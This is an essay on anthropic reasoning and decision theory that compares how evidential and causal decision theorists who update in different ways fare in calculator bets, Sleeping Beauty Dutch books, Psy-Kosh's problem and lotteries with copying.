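An EDT agent that never updates assigns X a probability of 1/2, whatever its calculator displays. It still bets on X at up to 99:1 when it sees "true", because its choice then wins in 0.99N places if X is true and loses in only 0.01N places if X is false. When it sees "false", it bets against X at the same odds, so an observer would conclude from its bets that it trusts the calculator.

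It also handles further evidence correctly. Suppose it consults a second calculator, equally reliable and independent of the first, and again sees "true". If X is true, 0.9801N copies see "true" both times, and if X is false, 0.0001N do, so the agent now accepts odds of 9,801:1. These odds are correct after two readings, but the updating EDT agent already accepted them after one.

*Operationalizing FDT* relies on the same mechanism when it says FDT agents should never update on observations. It adds that "wagers replace updates", so the agent's behaviour is mostly normal.

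As with the EDT halfer in Sleeping Beauty, this works only if the agent's choice is closely linked to the choices of others with the same evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a case where the link is weak. Ten people enter a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. God then offers everyone in a red jacket a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails. If everyone offered the bet accepts, one person wins on heads and ten lose on tails, so the policy of accepting is profitable only if C is greater than 9.

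An EDT agent that doesn't update still thinks heads and tails are equally likely when it sees its red jacket. Its only reason for caution is that nine other people may lose with it on tails. If its accepting raises the probability that each of them accepts by d, it counts the loss on tails as 1 + 9d dollars, and it accepts whenever the C dollars it would win on heads exceed that loss. With d = 1/3, the loss is $4, so it takes a bet that wins $5 on heads. If everyone in a red jacket does the same, the group loses $2.50 on average.

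The calculator bet is less vulnerable because there are so many copies. With a million copies and d of only 0.01, the non-updating agent counts about 9,901 wins if X is true and 101 losses per dollar staked if X is false, so it accepts 98:1, very close to the right odds. But the number of copies doesn't help an agent that cares only about its own winnings, which bets at even odds however reliable the calculator is.

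### Are beliefs an input to the decision or an output?

Christiano rejects the update because he thinks counting copies is inseparable from EDT. He argues that the usual justifications for updating are about decisions. Some count the observers across possible worlds who would see the same evidence, and others show that anyone who doesn't bet according to the updated probabilities can lose to a bookmaker. These arguments constrain how one should bet, and perhaps what one should expect to see next, but they do not show that an impartial agent should update before adding up the results for every copy.

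He concludes that updating describes what happens inside the EDT calculation. If "belief" means the odds at which one would bet, beliefs are an output of the calculation and the prior is its input. Principles such as simplicity can help one choose the prior, but updating does not change it. Similarly, he regards causation as a useful description of good decision-making, not as something a decision theory has to start from.

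On this view, an EDT halfer in Sleeping Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in tails as her input. She bets on tails at 2:1, so her output is a "belief" of 2/3 in tails, where "belief" means the probability implied by her bets rather than the credence she started with.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to what it calls pragmatism, the view that an update rule is worth having only if one acts on it and the resulting choices are good. It asks whether someone whose whole life consisted of one decision, with no bookmakers and no long run, would have no reason to form beliefs carefully. It also considers it arbitrary to let principles like simplicity select the prior but not the update rule.

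The essay's objection to fitting one's beliefs to one's decision theory or values applies here. One should enter the decision with 50% credence in X if EDT is correct and 99% if CDT is correct, but whether 139,926 is a quadratic residue does not depend on which decision theory is correct.

Christiano can accept part of this. Betting odds depend on what the agent values, so it isn't surprising that beliefs in the output sense do too. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the input, because a CDT agent needs the update and an EDT agent must do without it. Defending that difference requires saying that the input isn't a judgement about how likely X is given the evidence, which Christiano seems willing to say. This will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a person looking at the calculator should consider X probably true, whether or not there is anything to bet on.

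### Could 99.99% be right?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts the high odds, just as it defends the EDT thirder's bets in Sleeping Beauty.

One reader of Christiano's argument went further and claimed that the double count measures a real advantage. In the reader's variant, every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. At a stake of $1,000, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N copies lose $1,000 each, whether or not X is true. The total loss is 9.01N dollars, so nobody should want that bet. In Christiano's version, only copies who see "true" bet, so nobody loses if X is true. The reader concludes that this makes the bet much better, which is why the agent should accept such high odds.

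The conclusion fails a simple test. Take 200 statements, half of them true, and give each one to 100 copies. For each true statement, 99 copies see "true" and win $1, for a total gain of $9,900. For each false statement, one copy sees "true" and loses $1,000, for a total loss of $100,000. The copies lose $90,100 overall, half of what they would lose in the reader's variant, where twice as many bet. Christiano's version removes the losers when X is true, but also the winners when X is false. That trade looks favourable only to an agent that follows the disputed practice of giving the world with no losers 99% of the weight while also counting everyone in it.

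Another reader suggested that the agent goes wrong by ignoring the copies who see "false". If those copies can bet against X on the same terms, and the agent treats "follow your calculator" as a single decision for everyone, there are 0.99N winners and 0.01N losers whichever world is actual. The agent's credence in X then doesn't affect the decision, and it stops at 99:1. This removes the double count, but only when the other copies can bet. When they can't, the updating agent goes back to 9,801:1. It is strange for its odds to depend on this, since its evidence is the same.

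A machine can also learn this mistake through training. Reinforcement learning makes an act more frequent when reward follows it. Suppose many identical learners each receive the group's total winnings as their reward, and bets are offered at random either to those who saw "true" or to those who saw "false". When the bettors are right, 0.99N of them learn from a win, and when they are wrong, only 0.01N learn from a loss. The wins therefore produce more learning in total, and the learners come to favour a bet that loses money on average.

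### Proofs instead of calculators

An EDT agent that gives up updating on observations can still go wrong by updating on arguments, as a case with two proofs shows. Let Y1 and Y2 be independent mathematical statements, each with probability 1/2, and let X be the statement that both are true. Half of the agent's copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2. Every copy working on a true statement proves it, and no copy has time to try the other statement.

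An agent that has just proved Y1 should now give X a probability of 1/2, so it seems that it should accept even odds. But suppose it thinks that copies who proved Y2 are in a relevantly similar position and will choose as it does. If X is true, both halves have a proof and both win. If X is false, only its own half has a proof, so only its own half loses. Counting each half as one bettor, EDT values a bet that wins $1 or loses $L at

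½ × 2 − ½ × L

and accepts odds of up to 2:1. The table shows what happens if everyone with a proof bets at those odds, compared with even odds.

| Which statements are true (1/4 each) | Who has a proof | Total at 2:1 | Total at 1:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Both halves | +$2 | +$2 |
| Only Y1 | The Y1 half | −$2 | −$1 |
| Only Y2 | The Y2 half | −$2 | −$1 |
| Neither | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
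| Average | | −$0.50 | $0 |

A bookmaker can exploit this. Before an agent starts on its proof, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs the agent $1 if X is true and pays $1.10 if the agent's own statement is true but X is false. The agent accepts, because the two cases are equally likely. If the proof succeeds, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays the agent $0.70 if X is true and costs it $1.20 if X is false. The agent values this bet at ½ × 2 × 0.70 − ½ × 1.20 = $0.10 and accepts again. Overall, the agent loses $0.30 if X is true and $0.10 if only its own statement is true, and breaks even if its statement is false. A one-cent fee on the first bet, which the agent would still pay, makes the loss certain.

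The problem arises because some of the worlds the agent still considers possible contain more people with relevant evidence than others, and because the agent takes itself to be deciding for all of these people. The evidence doesn't have to be mathematical. If Y1 and Y2 were facts about the universe's expansion rate and its density of ordinary matter, and decisive experiments replaced the proofs, the odds would be the same.

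Updating on a proof often avoids this double counting. If every copy tries to prove Y1 and none makes mistakes, all N copies have the proof in every world where Y1 is true, so updating only rules out the worlds where Y1 is false. The case against updating on arguments is therefore weaker than the case against updating on calculators.

But real reasoners make mistakes. An agent that does its arithmetic mentally and makes random errors 1% of the time is in the same position as before, with its own reasoning in place of the calculator. *Operationalizing FDT* still lets the agent update "some amount" on logical arguments, and calls the resulting boundary between internal reasoning and an external calculator "arbitrary and ugly". The boundary seems hard to remove, because the agent has to trust at least one of the two to work out an expected utility, but will sometimes double count if it trusts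 both.

### Psy-Kosh's problem: ten people and no copies

The conflict in these cases involving copies also arises among ordinary people. It came up in a discussion of a puzzle by Yudkowsky, which appears alongside *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*. A hidden fact with a 50% chance of being true determines whether 18 of an agent's 20 copies wake in green rooms and two in red, or the reverse. Copies in green rooms can agree to give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one. If most rooms are green, the copies gain $12 in total, and if most are red, they lose $52. Before the copies wake, the policy of agreeing has an expected value of ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20. A copy who wakes in a green room becomes 90% confident that most rooms are green, and values agreeing at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60.

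Yudkowsky took this as an argument that an agent would modify itself to stop updating on self-locating evidence. The commenter Psy-Kosh replied, in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, that the puzzle doesn't need copies. Twenty people could draw marbles from a bucket containing either 18 green and two red or the reverse, and those with green marbles could face the same choice. If the puzzle is an argument against updating, it is also an argument against ordinary Bayesian updating on the colour of a marble.

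A simpler version is now known as Psy-Kosh's problem. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On tails, nine people chosen at random become "deciders", and on heads only one does. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not who else is. Deciders must say "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives the following amounts.

| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
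| --- | --- | --- |
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

Beforehand, the ten people should agree on "nay", which brings in $700 for certain, while "yea" brings in ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = $550 on average. But becoming a decider is evidence for tails, since each person had a 9/10 chance of becoming one on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads. Ordinary conditioning then makes tails 90% likely. If the deciders all choose alike, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, and the agreed policy looks like a mistake.

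The 90% is correct. To see this, suppose an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and answers for the whole group. The outsider should say "yea" after finding a decider and "nay" otherwise, which raises an average of $805 for the charity. In the original problem, the people who aren't deciders have equally good evidence for heads, but nobody asks them, so the decision is always based on evidence for tails, however the coin lands.

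One possible repair is to divide responsibility among the deciders, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for Yudkowsky's puzzle. A decider is then responsible for a ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads. "Yea" is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 700/9 = $140, so "nay" wins again. Yudkowsky initially found the proposal distasteful. The division cancels the extra count, but it requires the agent to value its act at less than the difference it expects the act to make.

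CDT doesn't need this repair, but it doesn't recommend a single policy. If a decider expects any other deciders to say "nay", saying "yea" yields $100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $10, while "nay" yields $700. If the decider expects the others to say "yea", "yea" yields an average of $910 and "nay" only 0.1 × 700 = $70. Both policies are therefore ratifiable. When the others choose independently, "yea" is better only if each of them says it with probability above about 71%.

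The prior agreement therefore matters for CDT agents. If they have agreed on "nay", each expects the others to say "nay" and has a strong reason to do the same, even after becoming 90% confident in tails. Without an agreement, they could end up saying "yea" and give up an average of $150.

An updating EDT agent says "yea" only if it thinks the others' choices are strongly correlated with its own. If it is sure the others will say "nay" when it says "nay", it must think there is at least a 77% chance that all eight will say "yea" when it says "yea". That is a high probability to assign to eight strangers, who may simply keep to the agreement. But if all ten people reason in the same way and know it, each EDT agent will break the agreement because it expects the others to break it too.

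## Awakenings that differ in an irrelevant detail: bets that defeat minimal updating

An EDT agent can apparently avoid double counting if it updates only by minimal-reference-class SSA. Under that rule, Beauty bets on tails at up to 2:1 and the agent with the calculator bets at up to 99:1, as both would have wanted beforehand. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has a short proof covering both cases, which assumes that copies decide alike exactly when they have the same evidence. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, found a Dutch book for a case in which copies decide alike on different evidence.

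### Why the minimal rule cancels the extra count

Let w be a complete history of a world, including what every copy of the agent does, and let U(w) be the total value of w. The agent is deciding which act a to perform when it sees x. Let P(w; a) be the prior probability of w if the agent does a whenever it sees x and otherwise keeps to its existing policy. Let P(x) be the prior probability that at least one copy sees x, and let n(x,w) be the number of copies that see x in w.

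The minimal rule discards the histories in which nobody sees x and rescales the rest, so w gets probability P(w; a) / P(x). The agent might be any of the n(x,w) copies who see x in w, and it spreads w's probability equally over them. Its credence that it is one particular copy in w is therefore

P(w; a) / (P(x) · n(x,w))

Whichever copy it is, EDT tells it to count the value of the whole history, because all the copies who see x do a together. Adding up over the n(x,w) copies, w contributes

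n(x,w) · U(w) · P(w; a) / (P(x) · n(x,w)) = U(w) · P(w; a) / P(x)

The n in the numerator, which comes from counting the whole history once for each copy the agent might be, cancels the n in the denominator, which comes from dividing the agent's credence among those copies.

P(x) is the same for every act, since what the agent does on seeing x can't affect whether it sees x. (This step fails if somebody predicts the choice without running a copy of the agent.) Histories in which nobody sees x add the same amount whatever a is. So the act that EDT recommends also maximises Σ P(w; a) · U(w) over all histories, which is the *ex ante* value.

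For example, suppose tails leads to 1,000 awakenings and Beauty wins $1 at each. She gives each tails awakening a credence of 1/2,000 and counts the full $1,000 at each one. The total is 1,000 × 1/2,000 × $1,000 = $500, the same as ½ × $1,000 on Sunday. The proof doesn't require the winnings to add up this way, because U(w) can depend on the copies' acts in any way.

The result is weaker if the agent might see several different things. The best policy still passes EDT's test for each piece of evidence, but a worse policy may pass too. Suppose Beauty always wakes once in a white room and once in a black one. She gets $10 if she presses a button on both days, $1 if she never presses it and nothing otherwise. If her policy is never to press, and she assumes in the white room that her choice there tells her nothing about the black room, she will expect to lose $1 by pressing.

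The proof uses that assumption, and Tewolde and colleagues build it into their version of EDT. In their version, if the agent changes its act at one point, its act also changes at every other point where it has the same information, and nowhere else. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adds that the agent must care about its copies' payoffs as much as its own.

### White, black and grey rooms

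The Dutch book in Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* targets the assumption about different evidence. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin has sides marked "Grey" and "Opposite". "Grey" makes Tuesday's room grey, and "Opposite" makes it the opposite of Monday's colour. On waking, Beauty sees the colour of the room and nothing else that could tell her about the coins or the day.

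Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the second coin landed Opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room.

| | White, Grey | White, Opposite | Black, Opposite | Black, Grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Monday's room | White | White | Black | Black |
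| Tuesday's room | Grey | Black | White | Grey |
| First bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Waking bets | −$24 | +$9 + $9 | +$9 + $9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

She accepts the first bet, which has an expected value of ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = $1. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out Black-Grey, the only world without one. Each of the other three worlds contains two awakenings, one of them in white, so halfers and thirders agree that each world has probability 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed Opposite is therefore 2/3.

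If it did, Beauty also wakes in a black room, where she faces the same bet for the same reasons. Accepting in white is strong evidence that she accepts in black, so EDT counts $18 on Opposite and values the bet at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +$4

She accepts. If she wakes in a black room, she reasons the same way and accepts too, so she loses $2 however the coins land. A CDT agent has the same credences but declines, because she counts only the ticket in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −$2.

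The waking bet is the mistake, since a policy of accepting it is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −$3 in advance. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she counts what she would win in a black one. But she leaves out what she would lose there, because a black-room ticket loses only in Black-Grey, which her white walls rule out.

Conitzer explains the failure as two errors that usually offset each other. An EDT agent counts an act once for every awakening *like* the present one, and a halfer fails to give a world extra weight for containing several awakenings *indistinguishable* from the present one. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the same awakenings fit both descriptions, so the errors cancel. Here the white and black awakenings are alike but distinguishable, so the agent still counts the act for both, but the halfer's credences no longer offset the extra count.

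### Can Beauty escape by denying the link?

Without special information, it seems natural for Beauty to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. If we see a stranger being kind to the person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. Conitzer admits that some backgrounds would support treating the two choices as unrelated. A brain scan might have shown, for example, that Beauty uses entirely separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. But the scan might equally have shown that the colour has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book has to work in only one such case to be a problem for EDT.

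The link doesn't have to be very strong. If accepting in white raises the probability of accepting in black by d, the waking bet's expected value under EDT is 2/3 × (9 + 9d) − 8, which is positive whenever d is above 1/3.

Disputing the credences doesn't help much either. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", Beauty also sees a piece of paper each time she wakes. A second coin toss decides whether the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, the minimal rule eliminates only the world where the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. One of the three remaining worlds is a heads world, so a halfer's credence in heads drops to 1/3 because of a colour that has nothing to do with the first coin. If she follows EDT and treats the colour as irrelevant to her choice, she will bet on tails at up to 4:1, and Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders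 works on her too.

John Pittard has objected that a halfer should stay at 1/2 in this case. A halfer could do so by treating the present awakening as a random draw from all of Beauty's awakenings in the actual world. Beauty would then be sure to see red if the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was red, but would have only a 1/2 chance of seeing red in each tails world, which brings her credence in heads back to 1/2. Conitzer added the grey room to block this reply. With two awakenings in every world, the random draw also gives 1/3 to each of the three worlds that contain a white room.

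Beauty could still get the right answer by leaving grey awakenings out of the reference class. Her credence in Opposite would then be 1/2, and she would value the waking bet at −$3, as she did beforehand. But the only apparent reason to leave them out is that the bookmaker doesn't come to grey rooms, and the probability of a coin toss shouldn't depend on which rooms a bookmaker visits.

The bookmaker also follows Hitchcock's rule that he should know no more than Beauty does, since he needs to know only the colour of the room. Beauty can know his entire strategy in advance and still lose.

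*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a simpler case for readers who don't accept Dutch books as a test of rationality. A three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a white room on heads, once in a black room on tails, and once in each room on edge. At each awakening she chooses "left", which pays $3 on heads or tails, or "right", which pays $2 per awakening on edge. In advance, always choosing left is worth 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always choosing right is worth 1/3 × $4 = $1.33. But when an EDT halfer wakes in the white room, she gives heads and edge probability 1/2 each. She then values left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and right at 1/2 × $4 = $2, so she chooses right.

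### Is EDT at fault, or the update?

Since every camp agrees on the credences in the white room, Conitzer blames EDT. He also gives a version without amnesia, in which one Beauty wakes only in white rooms, another wakes only in black rooms, and they share a bank account. Each counts the other's winnings, and together they lose $2. This is nearly the same case as the two proofs, with "I woke in white" in place of "I proved Y1". In the prisoner's dilemma, rational people who want different things can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. The two Beauties' joint loss is harder to excuse because they want exactly the same thing.

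*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* relies on EDT to protect halfers from Hitchcock's Dutch book. That protection disappears when the awakenings differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the room's paint. Real awakenings nearly always differ in some such way, which weakens the paper's case for halving.

CDT thirders also face a sure loss in a generalised version of the problem, so they don't win by elimination. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents this loss and attributes it to CDT letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. The paper concludes that halving is correct, because Briggs's Dutch book already works against EDT thirders. But Conitzer's works against EDT halfers and Hitchcock's works against CDT halfers, so there is now a Dutch book against each of the four combinations in some variant of the problem. Anyone who argues for one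 combination by eliminating the others therefore needs a reason to treat some variants as fairer than others.

Conitzer notes that his bets concern only how EDT treats other decisions by the same agent or a similar one, not what it recommends when a choice is evidence about an illness or a demon's behaviour. An evidential decision theorist could therefore retreat to a restricted version of EDT, though Conitzer doubts there is a coherent way to draw the line.

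The error may instead come from using updated credences in an EDT calculation. Beauty can be right that Opposite has probability 2/3 and still make a mistake by combining that probability with the winnings of a self who has different evidence.

### The same evidence and different choices

The red-jacket bet in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* violates the proof's assumption in the other direction, because people with the same evidence might not choose alike. One of the ten people wears red if the coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. The bet wins 1 + C dollars on heads and loses $1 on tails.

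The group gains from accepting only if C is above 9, and the same threshold applies to each person individually. Before the toss, a plan to accept is worth

½ × 1/10 × (1 + C) − ½ × 1 = (C − 9)/20

to any one of them, because each has only a 1/10 chance of getting the jacket on heads.

Someone who finds themselves in red and follows the minimal rule still gives heads probability 1/2, because somebody was going to be in red either way. If they are selfish, they value the bet at ½ × (1 + C) − ½ × 1 = C/2 and accept whenever C is positive. With C = 5, each person in red thinks the bet is worth $2.50, although accepting it costs each of the ten people 20 cents on average.

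An impartial person may go wrong too. The ten deliberate in the same way, but the essay suggests that unconscious differences might still lead them to choose differently. If their choices are linked with strength d, an impartial EDT agent that follows the minimal rule accepts when C is above 9d. An agent that updates in the ordinary way gives tails a probability of 10/11 and accepts when C is above 9 + 90d.

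| Strength of the link, d | Smallest C accepted under the minimal rule | Smallest C accepted after an ordinary update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 54 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 |

The right threshold is 9 in every row. The minimal rule gives 9 only when the link is perfect, and the ordinary update gives 9 only when there is no link. In between, an agent who uses the minimal rule accepts some bad bets, and an agent who uses the ordinary update turns down some good ones.

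The essay uses this to argue that people who choose their beliefs by whether they lead to *ex ante* optimal bets have no special reason to choose the minimal rule. It does not argue for a different update rule. That seems right, but the example also makes the minimal rule look implausible for a simpler reason. The ten people exist however the coin lands, and God picks the wearer at random, so each of them had a smaller chance of a red jacket on heads. Refusing to update therefore means ignoring ordinary evidence, like a marble drawn from a bucket.

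### Identifying with whatever chooses alike

Oesterheld knew about Conitzer's example when he gave his proof, and he suggested a repair based on an idea from *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), a post that Johannes Treutlein shared on the Alignment Forum. The idea is roughly that an agent should identify with every object in the world that is perfectly correlated with it. Oesterheld had developed it for a different problem, that of how an agent can tell which physical processes in a world count as instances of itself.

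The repair changes who counts as a copy. In a white room, Beauty now also identifies with her black-room self, whose choice always matches hers. The Black-Grey world contains a black-room self, so she can't rule it out. All four worlds keep their probability of 1/4, and the waking bet is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −$3. Copies again choose alike exactly when they count as being in the same position, so the cancellation in the proof holds.

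This is a lot to require of Beauty, who must treat a world without a white room as a real possibility while looking at white walls. The case "One Button Per World" in *Naturalized induction* shows how much can depend on such a judgement. There are two possible worlds, each containing one of two similar agents with a button. Pressing it creates 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is an instance of you. If the agent in the second world isn't, then the second world is not actual and you should press. If it is, you should not press under either CDT or EDT.

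The essay gives reasons to doubt that correlation can settle what counts as an instance of an agent. Two sorting programs can produce the same output for every input while working differently, so two agents could behave identically without having the same experience. Requiring a *perfect* correlation also creates a sharp cutoff. If d is 0.99, Beauty no longer identifies with her black-room self and rules out Black-Grey, but she still counts 99% of that self's winnings. She values the waking bet at 2/3 × 17.91 − 8 = $3.94, and the Dutch book works again. Partial identification might remove the cutoff, but the essay points out that a single number can't express how two processes depend on each other, so it is unclear how to convert a correlation into a probability of being someone.

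### Giving up empirical updates

Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the discussion of Christiano's calculator bet, concludes more simply from Conitzer's example that EDT shouldn't be combined with any empirical updating. He leaves open whether the same holds for updates on logical arguments. On this view, Beauty uses the prior over all four worlds to evaluate accepting in coloured rooms, gets −$3 and declines. She doesn't need to decide who counts as herself, and a weaker correlation causes no sudden change.

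Christiano himself suggested excluding only the worlds in which the agent's decision has no effect. Excluding them is harmless, because they add the same amount to every option. In the white room, this rule wouldn't exclude Black-Grey, since Beauty's decision is linked to what she does there. But Finnveden sees no point in an update that never changes a decision.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* claims that the red-jacket bet also defeats an agent that skips even the minimal update. Whether it does depends on what the agent leaves open. An agent that takes its own red jacket for granted and gives heads probability 1/2 is in the position described above, and can go wrong. Suppose instead that an impartial agent evaluates the plan "accept if I am in red" from before it knew whether it would get a jacket. On heads, it has a 1/10 chance of winning 1 + C dollars itself and a 9/10 chance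 that someone else is in red, whose choice it influences to degree d. The plan is worth

½ × (1/10 + 9d/10) × (1 + C) − ½ × (1 + 9d) = (1 + 9d)(C − 9)/20

This is positive only when C is above 9, whatever the value of d. For a selfish agent the value is (C − 9)/20, with the same threshold. So an agent that evaluates its policy using the prior, including its uncertainty about its own jacket, handles both cases.

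The drawback is that its decisions depend on worlds it knows are not actual. In the white room, Beauty turns down a bet with an expected value of +$4 under EDT, given her evidence, because of a loss she would have suffered in Black-Grey. Finnveden accepts this, but a defender of updating sees no reason for Beauty to care about that loss once she knows the walls are white. A CDT agent also declines the bet, but without considering Black-Grey.

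## Buying a lottery ticket and copying the winner

In the bets so far, the agent's choice affects how much its copies win but not how many copies there are. Finnveden describes a case in which the agent decides how many observers will share its evidence. In that case, an EDT agent that updates by SIA can make itself confident of winning a lottery.

### The plan and its expected value

The agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can give the charity $10 or spend the $10 on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind. Finnveden calls one plan "buy and copy". The agent buys the ticket, and if it loses, it makes no copies. If it wins, it gives the $100 to the charity and then creates 1,000 copies in the state of mind it has now, as it considers whether to adopt this plan.

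The ticket raises $1 for the charity on average, so the agent should donate the $10. But consider what it should believe if it adopts the plan. If the ticket loses, only one observer ever has its present evidence. If the ticket wins, 1,001 do, namely the original before the draw and the copies after it. SIA multiplies each outcome's prior by these numbers, which gives 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 for winning and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for losing. So

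P(win | buy and copy) = 10.01 / (10.01 + 0.99) = 0.91

Under EDT, the plan is worth 0.91 × $100 = $91. If the agent doesn't buy the ticket, it makes no copies and the charity gets $10, so the agent buys the ticket.

With k copies instead of 1,000, the agent's credence in winning is (k + 1)/(k + 100), and EDT recommends the plan for any k above 10.

| Copies made after a win | Credence in winning if it buys | Value of buying under EDT with SIA |
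| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | $1 |
| 10 | 10% | $10 |
| 100 | 50.5% | $50.50 |
| 1,000 | 91% | $91 |

The 91% figure is accurate as a share of observers. If 100 agents carry out the plan and one of them wins, 1,100 observers consider the plan at some point, and 1,001 of them live in a world where the ticket won. But all 1,001 are counting on the same $100, so the hundred agents raise $100 in total, when they could have given $1,000. Finnveden thinks this comes close to refuting the combination of EDT and SIA, though he allows that someone might find a way to repair it.

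This mistake differs from accepting bad odds because the agent's choice changes the total by which SIA divides its weights. That total is 11 if the agent buys a ticket and 1 if it doesn't, whereas in Sleeping Beauty it is the same whether or not Beauty bets. The agent chooses the plan because it fills the winning world with observers who have the agent's evidence, although these observers win nothing and give nothing to the charity. The single factor of n that SIA puts into the probabilities is enough to cause this mistake. EDT doesn't also multiply the payoff by the number of copies here, because the charity receives the $100 only once.

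### A causal agent keeps the $10

A CDT agent that updates by SIA can also be 91% confident of winning, but it still doesn't buy. Suppose it fully expects to carry out the plan. The original has a weight of 1 and the copies have a total weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent gives probability 1/11 to being the original and 10/11 to being a copy. If it is a copy, the ticket has already won, the charity already has the $100, and nothing the agent does now makes a difference. If it is the original, buying raises $1 on average and donating raises $10. The two options are therefore worth

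Buying: 1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × 100 = $91.00

Donating: 1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 100 = $91.82

If the agent is sure it will follow the plan, donating is still better by 82 cents, so it has a reason to abandon the plan. If it instead expects to donate, it knows that it is the original, and donating is better by the full $9, so not buying is the only ratifiable policy.

The CDT and EDT agents agree that buying is worth $91 but disagree about what donating is worth. The EDT agent compares the $91 with the value of donating in a world where it never had any copies, while the CDT agent holds fixed the chance that it is a copy whose charity has already been paid.

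### *The Anthropic Trilemma*

Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) describes an early version of the idea. A person who runs as a computer program buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, then suspends the program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the program without copying it. After the person wakes but before they see the result, SIA gives odds of about 1,000:1 that they have won.

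Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept any of the possible responses. One is to agree that people could have such "anthropic psychic powers". Another, which Bostrom suggested to him, is to expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. That violates the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, because a person who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen. A third is to deny that one can meaningfully expect to be one's future self rather than somebody else. A fourth is to deny that a trillion identical copies count for more than one, but this would not avoid the problem if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot it before the merger.

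The trick doesn't work with quantum branching. Yudkowsky notes that when a quantum state branches, the branches divide the original's measure, which determines their probability, and merging them adds their measures back together. No such rule keeps the total constant when a program is copied onto more processors.

Finnveden turns Yudkowsky's puzzle about what to expect into a decision problem. In Yudkowsky's version, SIA gives the gambler no reason to expect a win before buying a ticket, because the copies who will later see "You won!" don't have the gambler's present evidence. Finnveden removes this difference by returning the copies to the state of mind of someone who hasn't decided yet.

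The charity also makes the decision easier to interpret, because Finnveden's agent values only the charity's income. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* considers a person who values the average welfare of their copies. It concludes that this person wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now for two bars that go to a single winning copy, because one copy makes up so little of the average. This person's stake on winning therefore reflects how they value copies as well as what they expect.

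### Lazy Adam

SSA has a counterpart to the lottery, which Bostrom calls "Lazy Adam" in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of that happening is normally one in ten thousand.

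Suppose that having a child would bring the total number of people who ever live to two billion, and take all observers as the reference class. If the deer comes, everyone who ever lives is among the first two people, but if it doesn't, only one in a billion is. Adam knows that he is among the first two, so SSA gives the deer a weight of 1/10,000 and its absence a weight of about 1/1,000,000,000. The odds are about 100,000:1 that the deer will come, so Adam doesn't need to get up.

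The lottery player arranges for many observers who share its evidence to exist if it wins, whereas Adam arranges for many observers who lack his evidence to exist if the deer doesn't come. Under SIA, Adam's credence that the deer will come stays at one in ten thousand, because exactly two people have the evidence of being among the first two whether or not it comes.

Adam's strange belief doesn't depend on EDT. Bostrom's "Quantum Joe" example shows this, because Joe has no choice to make once his device is running. Joe is alone in the universe and has built a device that outputs a random digit, then creates 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is 0. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9% sure that the digit will be 0, although he knows that the physical chance of this is 10%.

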